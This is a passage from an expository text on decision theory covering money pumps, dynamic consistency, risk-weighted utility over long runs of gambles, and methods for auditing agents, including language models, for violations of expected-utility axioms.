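An agent that picks b and a* in the three-event test violates P2, but it gets the act it prefers each time, so neither choice leaves it worse off by its own standards. Defenders of expected utility have therefore looked for situations where the same preferences lead to a loss. Their main tool is the *money pump*, a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Whether the agent loses depends on how far ahead it looks and whether it sticks to its plans.

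### Why the trades must be spread over time

The best-known money pumps exploit cyclic preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) adapts an example from 1955 in which a dean offers you a full professorship at $5,000. You would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000. You prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, but you prefer the original full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges you $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes you have the original offer and $60 less.

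This trick doesn't work on an agent that can rank all its options from best to worst, as an agent with a certainty preference can. If every trade moves the agent up its ranking, it can't end up back where it started with less money. The trader has to wait for the ranking to change, which can happen when the agent learns something. Act a yields 16 paperclips unless the first event occurs. Once the agent learns that it has not occurred, a changes from a half chance of 16 to a certain 16. If the agent satisfied P2 and kept judging the remaining possibilities as it did before, this news could not reverse its preference between a and b.

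### A pump for the three-event acts

Both acts pay nothing if the first event occurs, which has probability ½. Otherwise, act a pays 16 paperclips, while act b pays 9 with probability 0.49 or 25 with probability 0.51. The agent has square-root utility and will give up as much as 0.05 of expected utility for certainty. It owns act a, and a trader charges fees that lower the agent's utility by a fixed amount.

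1. Before the agent learns anything, the trader offers to swap a for b for a fee of 0.005. The expected utility of b is 2.01 and that of a is 2, so the agent pays.
2. If the first event occurs, trading stops. If it doesn't, b is now a gamble with an expected utility of 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 5 = 4.02. The trader offers a sure 16 in its place for a fee of 0.02. This leaves the agent with a certain utility of 3.98. It would be giving up 0.04 for certainty, which is within its limit, so it pays again.

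The agent ends up with nothing if the first event occurs and 16 paperclips if it doesn't, the same as if it had kept a. But it has paid 0.005 in the first case and 0.025 in the second. An ordinary paperclip agent would buy b and then refuse to swap back.

Decision theorists call this pattern *dynamic inconsistency*. At the start, the agent prefers the plan to get b and keep it, but when the time comes, it prefers to do something else.

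### Three ways to handle the offers

The agent above is *myopic*, because it treats each offer as if it were the only one. An agent that plans ahead does no better if it never asks whether it will carry out its plan. It would buy b intending to keep it, and then pay to swap back.

A *foresighted* agent works backwards from the last decision. It predicts that it would give up b for the sure 16, so buying b would leave it with a minus both fees. It therefore keeps a and pays nothing. But it goes without b, which it prefers and could have had for 0.005 if it could commit to keeping it.

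The trader can still get money from the foresighted agent by changing the offers. Suppose the agent owns b and knows that, if the first event does not occur, the trader will offer to swap b for a sure 16, free of charge. The agent knows it would accept, which would turn b into a. The trader now offers to cancel the later offer for a fee of 0.005. The agent pays because it still prefers b less 0.005 to a. Whatever happens, it ends up 0.005 worse off than if it had refused both offers and kept b, even though it knew about all the offers in advance and predicted its own choices correctly.

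The philosopher Edward McClennen defended *resolute* choice, in which an agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out. A resolute agent buys b and keeps it, and would never pay to have a later offer cancelled. But it has to turn down a sure 16 that it would normally take at that point.

The table shows where each agent ends up, with the expected utility of the result as calculated at the start:

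| Agent | If it starts with a | If it starts with b |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | a, less both fees (1.985) | a (2.000) |
| Foresighted | a (2.000) | b, less a fee (2.005) |
| Resolute | b, less a fee (2.005) | b (2.010) |

The myopic and foresighted agents each give something up to get what they could have kept anyway, but under different sets of offers. The resolute agent does as well as an ordinary paperclip agent in both columns.

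### Gustafsson's arguments for independence

Gustafsson's money pump for independence uses an offer to cancel a later offer. It works on any agent that prefers one lottery to another but reverses that preference when each lottery has the same chance, below 100%, of going ahead.

The Allais choices require a different pump, because we can't infer from them what the agent would prefer after learning that the shared payment was off. Gustafsson therefore uses only the two preferences that make up the violation, which here are b over a and a* over b*. Suppose the agent will own a if a fair coin lands heads and b* if it lands tails. After the toss, a trader will offer to swap a for b, or b* for a*, for a fee of 0.004. The agent would accept either swap. But before the toss, apart from the fee, the agent's prospects are the same with or without the swaps. It has a 25% chance of getting nothing,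 a 50% chance of 16 paperclips, a 12.25% chance of 9 and a 12.75% chance of 25.

A foresighted agent can see that it will pay 0.004 for the lottery it already has. If the trader offers before the toss to cancel the swaps for 0.002, the agent accepts, and so pays to keep a lottery it already owned. The argument assumes that the agent prefers a lottery to the same lottery less a fee. Buchak accepts this assumption, since her theory respects stochastic dominance.

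An agent can also break independence more mildly, by preferring one lottery to another but becoming indifferent when each has only a partial chance of going ahead. Gustafsson makes the preferred lottery slightly worse, so that the agent still prefers it on its own but prefers the other when each has only a partial chance. The pump then works again. This step also requires complete and transitive preferences and a further dominance principle.

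### The weaker argument for continuity

Suppose an agent violates P6 by adding 0.05 to the utility of any sure outcome. It owns a lottery that pays 16 paperclips, except for a one-in-a-billion chance of paying only 9. The agent will pay 0.04 to remove that chance. It would pay the same if the chance were one in a trillion, so a trader can collect a fixed fee while taking on arbitrarily little risk.

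Gustafsson describes this as almost a money pump. The agent does not lose in every case, because in the rare case where the lottery would have paid 9, it now has 16. To call the agent irrational, Gustafsson needs an additional principle, that one shouldn't pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of a benefit. He admits that this principle may be less plausible than the rule against paying for what one could keep for free. Someone who thinks certainty is infinitely more valuable than near-certainty would reject it. Part of the argument also assumes independence.

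Some violations of continuity can't lead to a sure loss. Gustafsson mentions an agent that first minimises the chance of the worst outcome and considers the next-worst only to break ties. It satisfies all the other axioms, and no series of trades can leave it worse off in every state.

The money-pump case therefore depends mostly on independence. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, applies both arguments to agents that treat very small probabilities as zero, a policy some philosophers recommend for gambles with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Such agents violate both continuity and independence, and Kosonen concludes that the money pump for independence is what undermines the policy.

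### Hammond's argument without a trader

The economist Peter Hammond reached expected utility without any fees or losses. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considers rules that tell an agent what it may choose at every point in every possible decision tree, meaning a diagram of choices and chance events in order. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted a plain-language summary that Hammond approved. Its main premises are:

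- **Consequentialism.** If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable choices lead to the same consequences in both, whatever the shape of the trees. Consequences include everything that ought to affect the decision, such as regret.
- **Consistency.** What the agent may choose at any point depends only on the part of the tree still ahead, not on how it got there.
- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule covers every finite tree one can build from the consequences in question.

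These conditions all hold exactly when the agent follows complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence and a restricted form of the sure-thing principle. If the preferences are also continuous, they can be represented by expected utility.

The conflict appears when the agent with a certainty preference chooses only after learning that the first event has not occurred. Consistency requires it to choose as it would if the sure 16 and the gamble were its only options from the start, so it takes the 16, which amounts to choosing a. Consequentialism requires it to end up with the act it would have chosen between a and b at the start, which is b. The foresighted agent gives up consequentialism, because what it gets depends on when it chooses. The resolute agent gives up consistency, because it refuses a sure 16 that it would have taken if the decision had begun there.

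### Seidenfeld's choice of axiom

In *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”* (1988), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld asked whether someone who wants to relax expected utility should give up independence or the requirement that the agent can rank all its options. According to the journal's *Editors' Note*, he argued for giving up the complete ranking, because dropping independence leads to a kind of incoherence in sequences of decisions. Isaac Levi's theory of incomplete preferences avoids this incoherence. Gustafsson would reject incomplete preferences too, since he has a separate money-pump argument for completeness.

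Seidenfeld's objection about incoherence is different from the objection that the agent wastes money. Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, reads him as saying that a foresighted agent is not irrational to pay the fee. On this view, keeping b for free was never really an option, because the agent would have swapped it later. Thoma finds this unconvincing because only the agent's habit of following its current preference prevents it from refusing the later swap, and that habit also has to be justified.

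### May a rational agent stick to its plan?

Gustafsson rejects six versions of resolute choice as answers to money pumps. If the agent sticks to its plan while preferring not to, he thinks it is irrational at that moment, because its preferences already take into account everything it cares about. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, the agent escapes only by giving up the preferences that made it exploitable, and the money-pump argument is meant to show that it should give them up. If adopting the plan makes the agent unable to do anything else, it has used an extra option, that of binding itself, and the trader can choose a situation where that option is missing or too expensive.

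The economist Mark Machina offers a different defence, arguing that past risks still matter. In a passage Thoma quotes from Machina (1989), *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, he describes a risk that did not come about as "gone in the sense of having been consumed". The resolute agent has faced a 50% chance of getting nothing, which can affect how it now compares 16 paperclips with the gamble.

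Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. Once the coin favours Abigail, however, she would rather give Abigail the treat than toss again. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat by a fair toss is a different outcome from her getting it by favouritism. Past chances matter here because they affect whether the result is fair. He sees no similar reason to care whether one is following a plan, and thinks that caring about this for its own sake is irrational.

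Thoma thinks the disagreement depends on what the agent ultimately wants. If it wants particular gambles for their own sake, the foresighted agent does nothing wrong, since at each point it chooses the gamble it wants most among those it expects to be able to get. But then one can't even defend dominance, because an agent could want certainty so much that it accepted a worse outcome in every state.

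Alternatively, the agent might want only outcomes. Paying to keep b is then a mistake, because it leaves the agent worse off in every state. But its preferences among gambles are then only views about how to pursue those outcomes. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster that wants only cookies and must choose between 40 for sure and a coin toss for 100. Neither choice obviously serves its desire better, so a rational Cookie Monster could make either. By the same reasoning, the paperclip agent can avoid the loss by turning down the sure 16. That goes against its usual preference but not against anything it ultimately wants, and the agent still violates P2.

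Thoma's second answer suits an agent that cares only about the paperclips it gets. Gustafsson's objection is weaker for such an agent, because he assumes that preferences among gambles are part of what an agent cares about. The drawback of Thoma's answer is that if the agent can set aside its preference for certainty whenever it has a plan, we can no longer predict its choices from that preference.

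### Does a possible loss show inconsistency?

Gustafsson also assumes that if a set of preferences forces an agent into irrational choices in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. Someone who rejects this could say that money pumps show at most a lack of prudence. An agent that never meets a trader who exploits its preferences loses nothing, and one that does might sensibly decline some offers, as people avoid casinos. This reply fits the myopic agent best. Declining protects the foresighted agent when it starts with a, but when it starts with b, declining to pay the fee leads to the outcome it wants to avoid.

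Even agents that maximise expected utility can face offers that leave them with less than they could have had. Suppose a trader makes you an endless series of offers, each for more money. You may stop after any offer and keep what you have, but if you accept them all, you must return everything and pay a little extra. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later. Gustafsson concludes that forgoing a sure gain does not show that an agent is irrational, but paying for something it could have kept does. By that standard, the foresighted agent that stays with a has done nothing wrong.

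The argument against P2 violations thus depends on three premises that critics can deny:

- Only the options still ahead bear on whether a choice is rational. McClennen and Machina reject this.
- A plan counts as available even if the agent knows it won't carry it out. Seidenfeld, as Thoma reads him, rejects this.
- Vulnerability in one possible situation is enough to condemn the preferences everywhere. Someone who sees only imprudence rejects this.

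Critics who recommend resolute choice must themselves show that an agent can rationally either act against its current preference among gambles or let past risks shape that preference.

### What happens over a long run of gambles

Resolute choice creates a problem for the people who rely on it. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) starts from Paul Samuelson's report that he offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. A hundred bets bring in $5,000 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of an overall loss.

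Buchak's theory seems to explain both answers. An agent with linear utility and the risk function r(p) = p² values one bet at −$100 + ¼ × $300 = −$25, so it refuses. It values two bets together at −$12.50, three at about $9 and a hundred at more than $4,000. Good and bad luck tend to cancel out in a long series, so the worst results become very unlikely.

In real life, the bets come one at a time. A resolute agent that expects a hundred of them accepts them all. A foresighted agent that knows which bet is the last foresees that it will refuse that one, so it treats the one before it as a single bet and refuses that too, and so on back to the first. It misses an almost certain gain, and would pay thousands of dollars to be bound to accept all the bets. If it doesn't know when the series will end, it can't reason backward from the last bet, and it may accept them too.

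Thoma argues that life is a long series of small gambles, from investments to choosing a restaurant. A resolute agent that takes all of them into account will treat each one almost exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would. Its caution about small risks disappears, although explaining such caution was part of the appeal of Buchak's theory. The agent could keep its caution by considering each gamble separately. But it could then justify almost any choice by grouping its gambles differently, so its risk function would neither constrain its choices nor help us predict them.

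The effect on the agent with a certainty preference is more sudden. If it gives special value only to complete certainty, a* loses that value once the agent counts its future gambles, so a resolute version of this agent will choose b* and satisfy P2.

Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* proves that, for any continuous risk function, a long enough series makes Buchak's agent favour the option with the higher average. The same is true of many concave utility functions, but there are wide exceptions. An agent whose absolute risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth keeps its original preference however long the series. When two options have the same average, a cautious agent can go on preferring the safer one forever.

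The series may also have to be extremely long. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for sure with a 1% chance of curing 101. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number of people cured prefers the risky option only if it will face the choice more than 2,540 times.

Wilkinson says that 11 repetitions are enough for Buchak's agent with r(p) = p² to prefer the risky option, but this must be a mistake. The chance of curing anyone in 11 attempts is only about 10%, which the agent weights at about 1%, so the risky series is worth about 1.1 cures against a certain 11. With this risk function, a gamble is worth its average minus half the average gap between two independent plays. For n repetitions that is about 1.01n − 5.67√n, which exceeds the n certain cures only when n is above roughly 320,000. An agent that faced the choice every day would need almost 900 years to get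 there. The correction strengthens Wilkinson's case that caution can persist over many repetitions.

High stakes are another exception, because a large enough risk can outweigh all the small gambles that lie ahead, however many there are. Buchak's agent will then differ from an expected-utility maximiser. Wilkinson's examples include choosing a career and a political leader's decision to start a war. Foresighted agents will also become more cautious near the end of their lives, when few gambles remain to balance the current one.

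## How can an agent's choices be audited for inconsistency?

An *audit* uses only an agent's choices to test whether any utility function and probabilities could account for them. Certainty equivalents are the simplest data to collect, but they are bad at separating concave utility from risk weighting. Suppose an agent finds a sure 13 paperclips exactly as good as an even chance of 9 or 25. It may have linear utility and the risk function r(p) = p², which makes the gamble worth 9 + ¼ × 16 = 13. Or it may maximise expected utility with the concave function u(x) = √(x − 9), which gives the gamble an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, equal to the utility of 13.

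Asking about other probabilities doesn't distinguish the two agents, because they give the same answer to every question about gambles that pay either 9 or 25. If the chance of 25 is p, the risk-weighted agent's certainty equivalent is 9 + 16p². The other agent's expected utility is 4p, so its certainty equivalent is 9 + (4p)², which is the same amount.

Concave utility and risk weighting can predict different choices when the prizes change. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) mentions a check of this kind. If a sure 13 is as good as an even chance of 9 or 25, an expected-utility maximiser must find two other gambles equally good: an even chance of 13 or 25, and a three-quarter chance of 25 with a quarter chance of 9. The risk-weighted agent values the first at 16 and the second at 18, so no utility function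 fits its answers. The check doesn't identify the cause of the inconsistency, because every answer involved a sure amount and a liking for certainty could also have distorted the answers.

### Changing the shared payment

The three-event test and Allais's gambles both vary a payment that the options share. If changing that payment reverses the agent's preference even once, no utility function alone can explain its choices. Passing one such test is much weaker evidence of consistency. For example, the agent with square-root utility and r(p) = p² passes the three-event test but fails on Allais's gambles.

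An observer can learn more by looking for the point at which the agent switches. Keep the probability of the first event at 0.5. The safe act pays 16 paperclips on the other two events, while the risky act pays 9 on the second and 25 on the third. Now raise the probability of the third event, at the expense of the second, until the agent switches to the risky act. Under expected utility, the switching point can't depend on what both acts pay on the first event. The table gives it for five agents and three shared payments:

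| Agent | Shared payment 0 | Shared payment 16 | Shared payment 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Logarithmic utility (of one more than the payment) | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Square-root utility, gives up 0.05 for certainty | 0.250 | 0.275 | 0.250 |
| Linear utility, r(p) = p² | 0.331 | 0.394 | 0.260 |
| Square-root utility, r(p) = p² | 0.354 | 0.411 | 0.291 |

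The three-event test set this probability at 0.255. That lies between the switching points of the agent that pays for certainty, so the test detects its inconsistency, but it is below every switching point of the two risk-weighted agents, so the test misses theirs. The observer would see the agent in the bottom row reverse its choice between the first two columns only at a probability between 0.354 and 0.411.

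The pattern across the columns also suggests why an agent's choices are inconsistent. The agent that pays for certainty moves its switching point only when the shared payment is 16, which makes the safe act certain. The risk-weighted agents also have different switching points at payments of 0 and 100, where neither act is certain.

Even a full set of switching points covers only the prizes the observer chose. An agent could choose consistently when the prizes are 9, 16 and 25 paperclips but inconsistently when they are thousands of paperclips.

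### Measuring utility with and without sure options

An auditor can also measure the same utility twice, once with sure amounts and once without, and compare the results. *Lottery Equivalents* (McCord and de Neufville, 1986) proposes measuring utility by comparing lotteries with other lotteries. McCord and de Neufville objected that the standard methods give different utility functions depending on the probabilities used, and that these methods use each answer to set the next question, which magnifies any bias.

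Suppose an agent is indifferent between a chance p of a large prize X and a chance q of a smaller prize x, with nothing otherwise. If the utility of nothing is zero, expected utility implies

u(x)/u(X) = p/q.

The observer asks the agent what chance p of a larger prize is as good as a chance q of a smaller prize x, once with q = 1, which makes x certain, and once with a smaller q. Under expected utility, the ratio p/q must be the same both times. Suppose the square-root agent gets a bonus of 0.1 for certainty, and the prizes are 16 and 25 paperclips. The agent finds a sure 16 as good as an 82% chance of 25, so the ratio is 0.82. It finds a 50% chance of 16 as good as a 40% chance of 25, so the ratio is 0.80. Multiplying the difference of 0.02 by 5, the utility of 25 paperclips, gives the bonus of 0.1. Andreoni and Sprenger's uncertainty equivalents apply the same idea to gambles that come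 ever closer to certainty.

The comparison does not detect an agent with linear utility and r(p) = p². That agent finds a sure 16 as good as an 80% chance of 25, because 0.8² × 25 = 16. It also finds a 50% chance of 16 as good as a 40% chance of 25, because both are worth 4. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.8 each time, so the observer concludes that the agent maximises the expected square root of the payoff.

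Common-ratio tests miss the inconsistency for the same reason. If both chances of winning shrink to a quarter of their original values, both weights shrink to a sixteenth of theirs, so the agent's choice never changes. Experimenters have run this kind of test on people more often than any other, but an observer who used only this test would judge a risk-weighted agent consistent.

A mismatch can also come from the way the observer asks. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, controlled for this by asking people for the sure amount that matched a gamble, then later giving them that amount and asking what probability would make the gamble match it. An agent that answers reliably will give the original probability, even if it weights probabilities. If it doesn't, its answers depend on the form of the question, and the observer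 can't yet attribute the mismatch to a violation of P2.

### The tradeoff method

Wakker and Deneffe's own method measures utility without using any probabilities in the calculation. The observer picks an event, such as a coin landing heads, and two small reference amounts, such as 1 and 4 paperclips. The procedure is then:

1. Offer 9 paperclips on heads and 4 on tails. Ask how much the agent would need on heads to accept 1 on tails instead of 4. Call the answer x₁.
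2. Offer x₁ on heads and 4 on tails, and ask the same question. Call the answer x₂.
3. Repeat until the amounts cover the range of interest.

Let w be the weight the agent gives to heads when heads has the better prize. The agent's indifference in the first step means that

w[u(x₁) − u(9)] = (1 − w)[u(4) − u(1)].

The right-hand side is the same at every step, and so is w. Each answer is therefore the same distance in utility above the one before, whatever w is. It could be the agent's own probability, a risk weight, or a weight that the observer can't interpret. The agents give these answers:

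| Agent | Start | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
| Linear utility, r(p) = p² | 9 | 18 | 27 | 36 |
| Square-root utility, r(p) = p² | 9 | 36 | 81 | 144 |

Equal steps indicate linear utility, and growing steps indicate concave utility. In *Relative concave utility for risk and ambiguity*, Baillon, Driesen and Wakker (2012) call 16 the *preference midpoint* of 9 and 25 if the agent values the step from 9 to 16 as much as the step from 16 to 25. They prove that under expected utility, an agent's utility is concave exactly when its preference midpoints never exceed the ordinary midpoints (here 17). Preference midpoints can also be used to compare the concavity of utility between agents that hold different beliefs or bet on different events.

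To audit an agent, the observer must compare the measured utilities with the agent's other choices. The agent in the middle row has linear utility, so under expected utility it should value an even chance of 9 or 25 at 17. It values the gamble at 13, a quarter of the way from 9 to 25, so it must be giving the better prize a weight of ¼. Blavatskyy describes later methods that build on this step to measure the whole weighting function.

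The observer can also repeat the procedure with reference amounts inside the range of the answers. With 16 and 19 in place of 1 and 4, the answers of the agent in the middle row rise in steps of 1 below 16 and in steps of 9 above 19. An expected-utility maximiser with linear utility would move in steps of 3 throughout. According to Wakker and Deneffe, the method can produce inconsistencies of this kind if and only if the agent violates expected utility, though the observer still has to find them.

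Wakker and Deneffe tried the tradeoff method on people who imagined choosing between two operations, with outcomes in years of life. For the 41 people whose answers they could analyse, the tradeoff method gave average values of 11.3, 17.0 and 23.1 years for the points a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way up the utility scale. Certainty equivalents gave 10.1, 15.2 and 21.4 years for the same points, which implies more caution. The gap was larger still when 20 of these people named probabilities, as they wanted an average chance of 53.5% where their tradeoff answers implied 25%. In a similar experiment with imaginary money, the results from tradeoffs and certainty equivalents did not differ significantly.

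The tradeoff answers gave similar utility curves for money and for years of life. Wakker and Deneffe therefore attribute people's extra caution about years of life to departures from expected utility rather than to more sharply curved utility. An observer who had collected only certainty equivalents would have attributed that caution to more sharply curved utility.

The method has two weaknesses as an audit. Each answer goes into the next question, so errors build up. If the errors are independent, the ninth answer has about three times the error of the first. An agent can also avoid thinking by adding the same amount each time. Sixteen of Wakker and Deneffe's 81 participants gave equally spaced answers, and the method cannot show whether they had linear utility or took this shortcut.

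### Testing a whole set of purchases

The observer can also let the agent spend a budget. Suppose one token pays a paperclip if it rains and another pays a paperclip if it stays dry. The agent makes two purchases:

| | Price of a rain token | Price of a dry token | Rain tokens bought | Dry tokens bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | 2 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Second purchase | 3 | 2 | 20 | 30 |

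If an expected-utility maximiser buys some of each token, the token's price must be proportional to the probability of its state multiplied by the slope of the utility curve at the number of paperclips the agent would have in that state. In the first purchase, the agent ends up with more paperclips if it rains. Concave utility is no steeper at the larger number, so the agent must consider rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. In the second, it ends up with more if it stays dry, so it must consider rain at most one and a half times as likely. No single set of probabilities allows both purchases if utility is concave. Neither purchase looks foolish on its own, and some less restricted preference over bundles of tokens would explain both.

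Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, extended this reasoning to any finite list of purchases and prices. They found a condition that the data satisfy if and only if some probabilities and some concave utility function account for the purchases. An observer can check the condition without assuming a formula for utility or knowing the agent's beliefs.

An agent with convex utility can fail the test without violating P2, because the condition requires concavity. *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2020) presents a method that can either require risk aversion or allow a taste for risk. It makes the problem finite by comparing each purchase only with affordable alternatives made up of amounts in the data. It also covers rival theories such as risk-weighted utility, so one can see which fits the data.

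Long lists of purchases nearly always contain some mistake, so a pass-or-fail test would be useless. Polisson and colleagues therefore also calculate an index devised by the economist Sydney Afriat. An index of 0.95 means the purchases fit the theory if we ignore every alternative that costs more than 95% of the budget. The agent has behaved as if it were willing to waste 5% of its money.

In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito ran tests of this kind on people. Most participants' choices fitted some utility function over bundles. They bought less of what became more expensive, as expected utility predicts, but the reductions were not the size the theory requires.

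The observer should vary the prices until the agent sometimes buys more dry tokens and sometimes more rain tokens. If a risk-weighted agent always buys more dry tokens, the two states stay in the same order, so its weights never change and it looks exactly like an expected-utility maximiser with different beliefs. It also helps to use a coin or a die with known probabilities, because odd purchases are then harder to attribute to odd beliefs.

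### Telling a reversal from chance

Many agents sometimes answer the same question differently, so the observer has to ask each question repeatedly and compare how often the agent picks the safe act. Random error alone can make these frequencies differ. The majority test of Echenique and Tserenjigmid is safer because it counts a difference as an inconsistency only if the agent's more frequent choice switches between questions.

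The majority test needs enough repetitions to show that one share is below half and the other is above it. The table gives rough numbers for an 80% chance of establishing both, with a one-sided test at the 5% level for each share:

| True shares choosing the safe act | Repetitions of each choice |
|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | about 10 |
| 30% and 70% | about 50 |
| 40% and 60% | about 200 |
| 45% and 55% | about 830 |

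Halving the distance between an agent's choice rate and one half roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect a preference, so it helps to find the switching points first. A probability halfway between them usually produces the clearest reversal, while one close to either point leaves the agent nearly indifferent in one of the choices.

Testing more pairs also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly classifying a consistent agent as inconsistent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 pairs, this raises the 50 repetitions in the table to about 100. An observer who searches many pairs for the most striking reversal should then confirm it with new answers, because the search favours reversals that arose by chance.

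Repeated answers count as fully separate observations only if they are independent. A language model that always picks its most probable next word will give nearly the same answer a hundred times, which provides little more evidence than asking once. Sampling with some randomness gives varied answers, but they still reflect only one wording of the question. If the model responds differently to different wordings, 50 answers to each of 20 wordings are closer to 20 observations than to 1,000.

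With a model of the errors, the observer can use all the choices together. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) uses one in which a language model becomes more likely to choose a gamble as the gamble's advantage over a sure amount grows. The utility of a gain x is x^ρ, and the weight of a probability p is exp[−β(−ln p)^α]. If α is 1, this weight is p^β.

The identification problem returns here. Under these formulas, a chance p of winning G, and otherwise nothing, has a certainty equivalent of

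G × exp[−(β/ρ)(−ln p)^α].

The certainty equivalent of a gamble with a single prize depends on the probability-weighting parameter β and the utility exponent ρ only through their ratio. With α = 1, linear utility and a squared probability (ρ = 1, β = 2) give the same certainty equivalents as square-root utility and an undistorted probability (ρ = ½, β = 1). Tak and colleagues report that prompting a model to show fear both distorted its probability weights and made its utility more concave, but certainty equivalents for single-prize gambles can't show whether both changed. The frequency of errors at different stakes might separate the two, but only if the model of error is right. Gambles with two positive prizes would be better evidence.

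### A graded measure

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) rates an agent with a number, α, instead of classifying it as consistent or inconsistent. This α is unrelated to the one in the weighting formula above. The agent's chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(α × EU), where EU is the option's expected utility on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If α is 0, the agent chooses at random. As α grows, the agent picks the best option more often. With α = 20 and two options whose expected utilities differ by 0.1, the agent picks the better one 88% of the time.

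The scale from 0 to 1 is necessary because choice probabilities depend only on α multiplied by differences in expected utility. Doubling every difference and halving α would leave them all unchanged. Beliefs and utilities are even harder to recover because they affect choices only through expected utility, so a more pessimistic belief can offset a higher utility. In Helzner's simulations, the estimates of α were fairly accurate, but those of beliefs and utilities remained vague.

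Choices between lotteries with stated probabilities should help, because they don't depend on the agent's beliefs. Helzner proves that a sufficiently varied set of such lotteries determines the utilities, given unlimited data. With a realistic amount of data, replacing 25 of 50 ordinary choices with choices between such lotteries narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by only 0.8% and did not detectably improve the estimate of α. Doubling the number of ordinary choices from 25 to 50 reduced the typical error in α by 27%.

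Helzner illustrated the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. In one task they chose which insurance claims to investigate, and in the other they chose among bets on urns, some with unclear contents. There were 30 claims and 30 bets. Each model first wrote an assessment of every item and then chose from menus of two to four. Helzner varied the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and collected about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. The table shows the estimated change in α for each unit of temperature:

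| Model and task | Change in α | 90% interval | Probability that α falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 99% |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 77% |

GPT-4o became less sensitive to expected utility as the temperature rose. On the urn problems, its α fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. The results for Claude are inconclusive. Helzner calculates that the insurance study could reliably detect only a change in α of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. The results also don't show that either model is more rational than the other, because α has a clear meaning only in comparisons within one design.

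A low α may mean that the agent chooses carelessly or that it follows some other rule with perfect reliability. A high α is also ambiguous, and this is a more serious problem for an audit. Helzner's statistical model described each item by 32 numbers, enough to fit separate beliefs for each of the 30 items, constrained only by the prior assumptions. A risk-weighted agent that ranked the urns reliably could therefore look like an expected-utility maximiser with pessimistic beliefs. Helzner makes the same point about agents that dislike unclear probabilities. The measure is useful for checking whether a change makes a model's choices more or less orderly, but it can't replace a test of P2.

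### A protocol, and its problems with language models

Since each method misses some agents, an audit should combine several of them:

1. State the probabilities and show what each option pays on each event. Let the agent learn the result before it has to make any other decision.
2. Include some choices where one gamble plainly dominates another. Both options should be risky, because an agent with a taste for certainty may choose a dominated sure outcome deliberately. Frequent failures here suggest that the agent has misunderstood the questions.
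3. Measure utility with the tradeoff method, using two sets of reference amounts, and compare the predictions with the agent's certainty equivalents.
4. For several sets of prizes, find the switching point at three or more shared payments. Only one of these should make the safe act certain.
5. Fix the number of repetitions, the test and the correction for multiple tests before collecting the main data. Ask each question in a new session, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
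6. Confirm any reversal with new wordings and new answers, and report the smallest violation that the audit could have detected.

The order of the options can change a language model's choice. If a model tends to pick whatever comes first, and the safe act comes second in one choice and first in the other, the model will seem to reverse its preference. Helzner found a position bias in preliminary trials and then presented each problem in three different orders. Balancing the order removes the false reversal, but a model that always picks the first option will then look indifferent, so the observer should also report how often the choice changed with the order.

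Wording is a harder problem, because there may be no neutral version. A table of numbered tickets may prompt a model to reason as Savage did, while a list of probabilities tests P2 less directly. Asking the question both ways shows whether an inconsistency depends on the presentation. If it appears in only one version, it reflects how the model reads the question as much as its attitude to risk.

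Language models' training data also includes discussions of the Allais paradox. A model offered a choice between a certain $1 million and a gamble that includes an 89% chance of $1 million may repeat the usual human answer or the textbook correction, and neither would show how it chooses elsewhere. The observer can change the prizes, probabilities and story while keeping the structure, then compare the model's choices with those it makes in the original problem. A large difference suggests that the model recognised the original, but a small difference is weaker evidence that it didn't, since a capable model may also recognise the structure.

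The most basic difficulty is that the stated outcomes may not be what the agent values. A model that chooses 16 paperclips in a text conversation receives no paperclips. It may be giving the answer it expects the user to approve of, or advice suited to a cautious person. In that case the table of payments leaves out what matters to it, and picking b and a* need not violate P2. The audit then tests whether the model's answers about paperclips are consistent, which is still useful to anyone who plans to rely on them. To learn about the agent's own attitude to risk, the observer needs choices with consequences that the agent demonstrably works for, such as points in a game it was trained to win.

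## What risk attitudes do learned agents have, and are they consistent?

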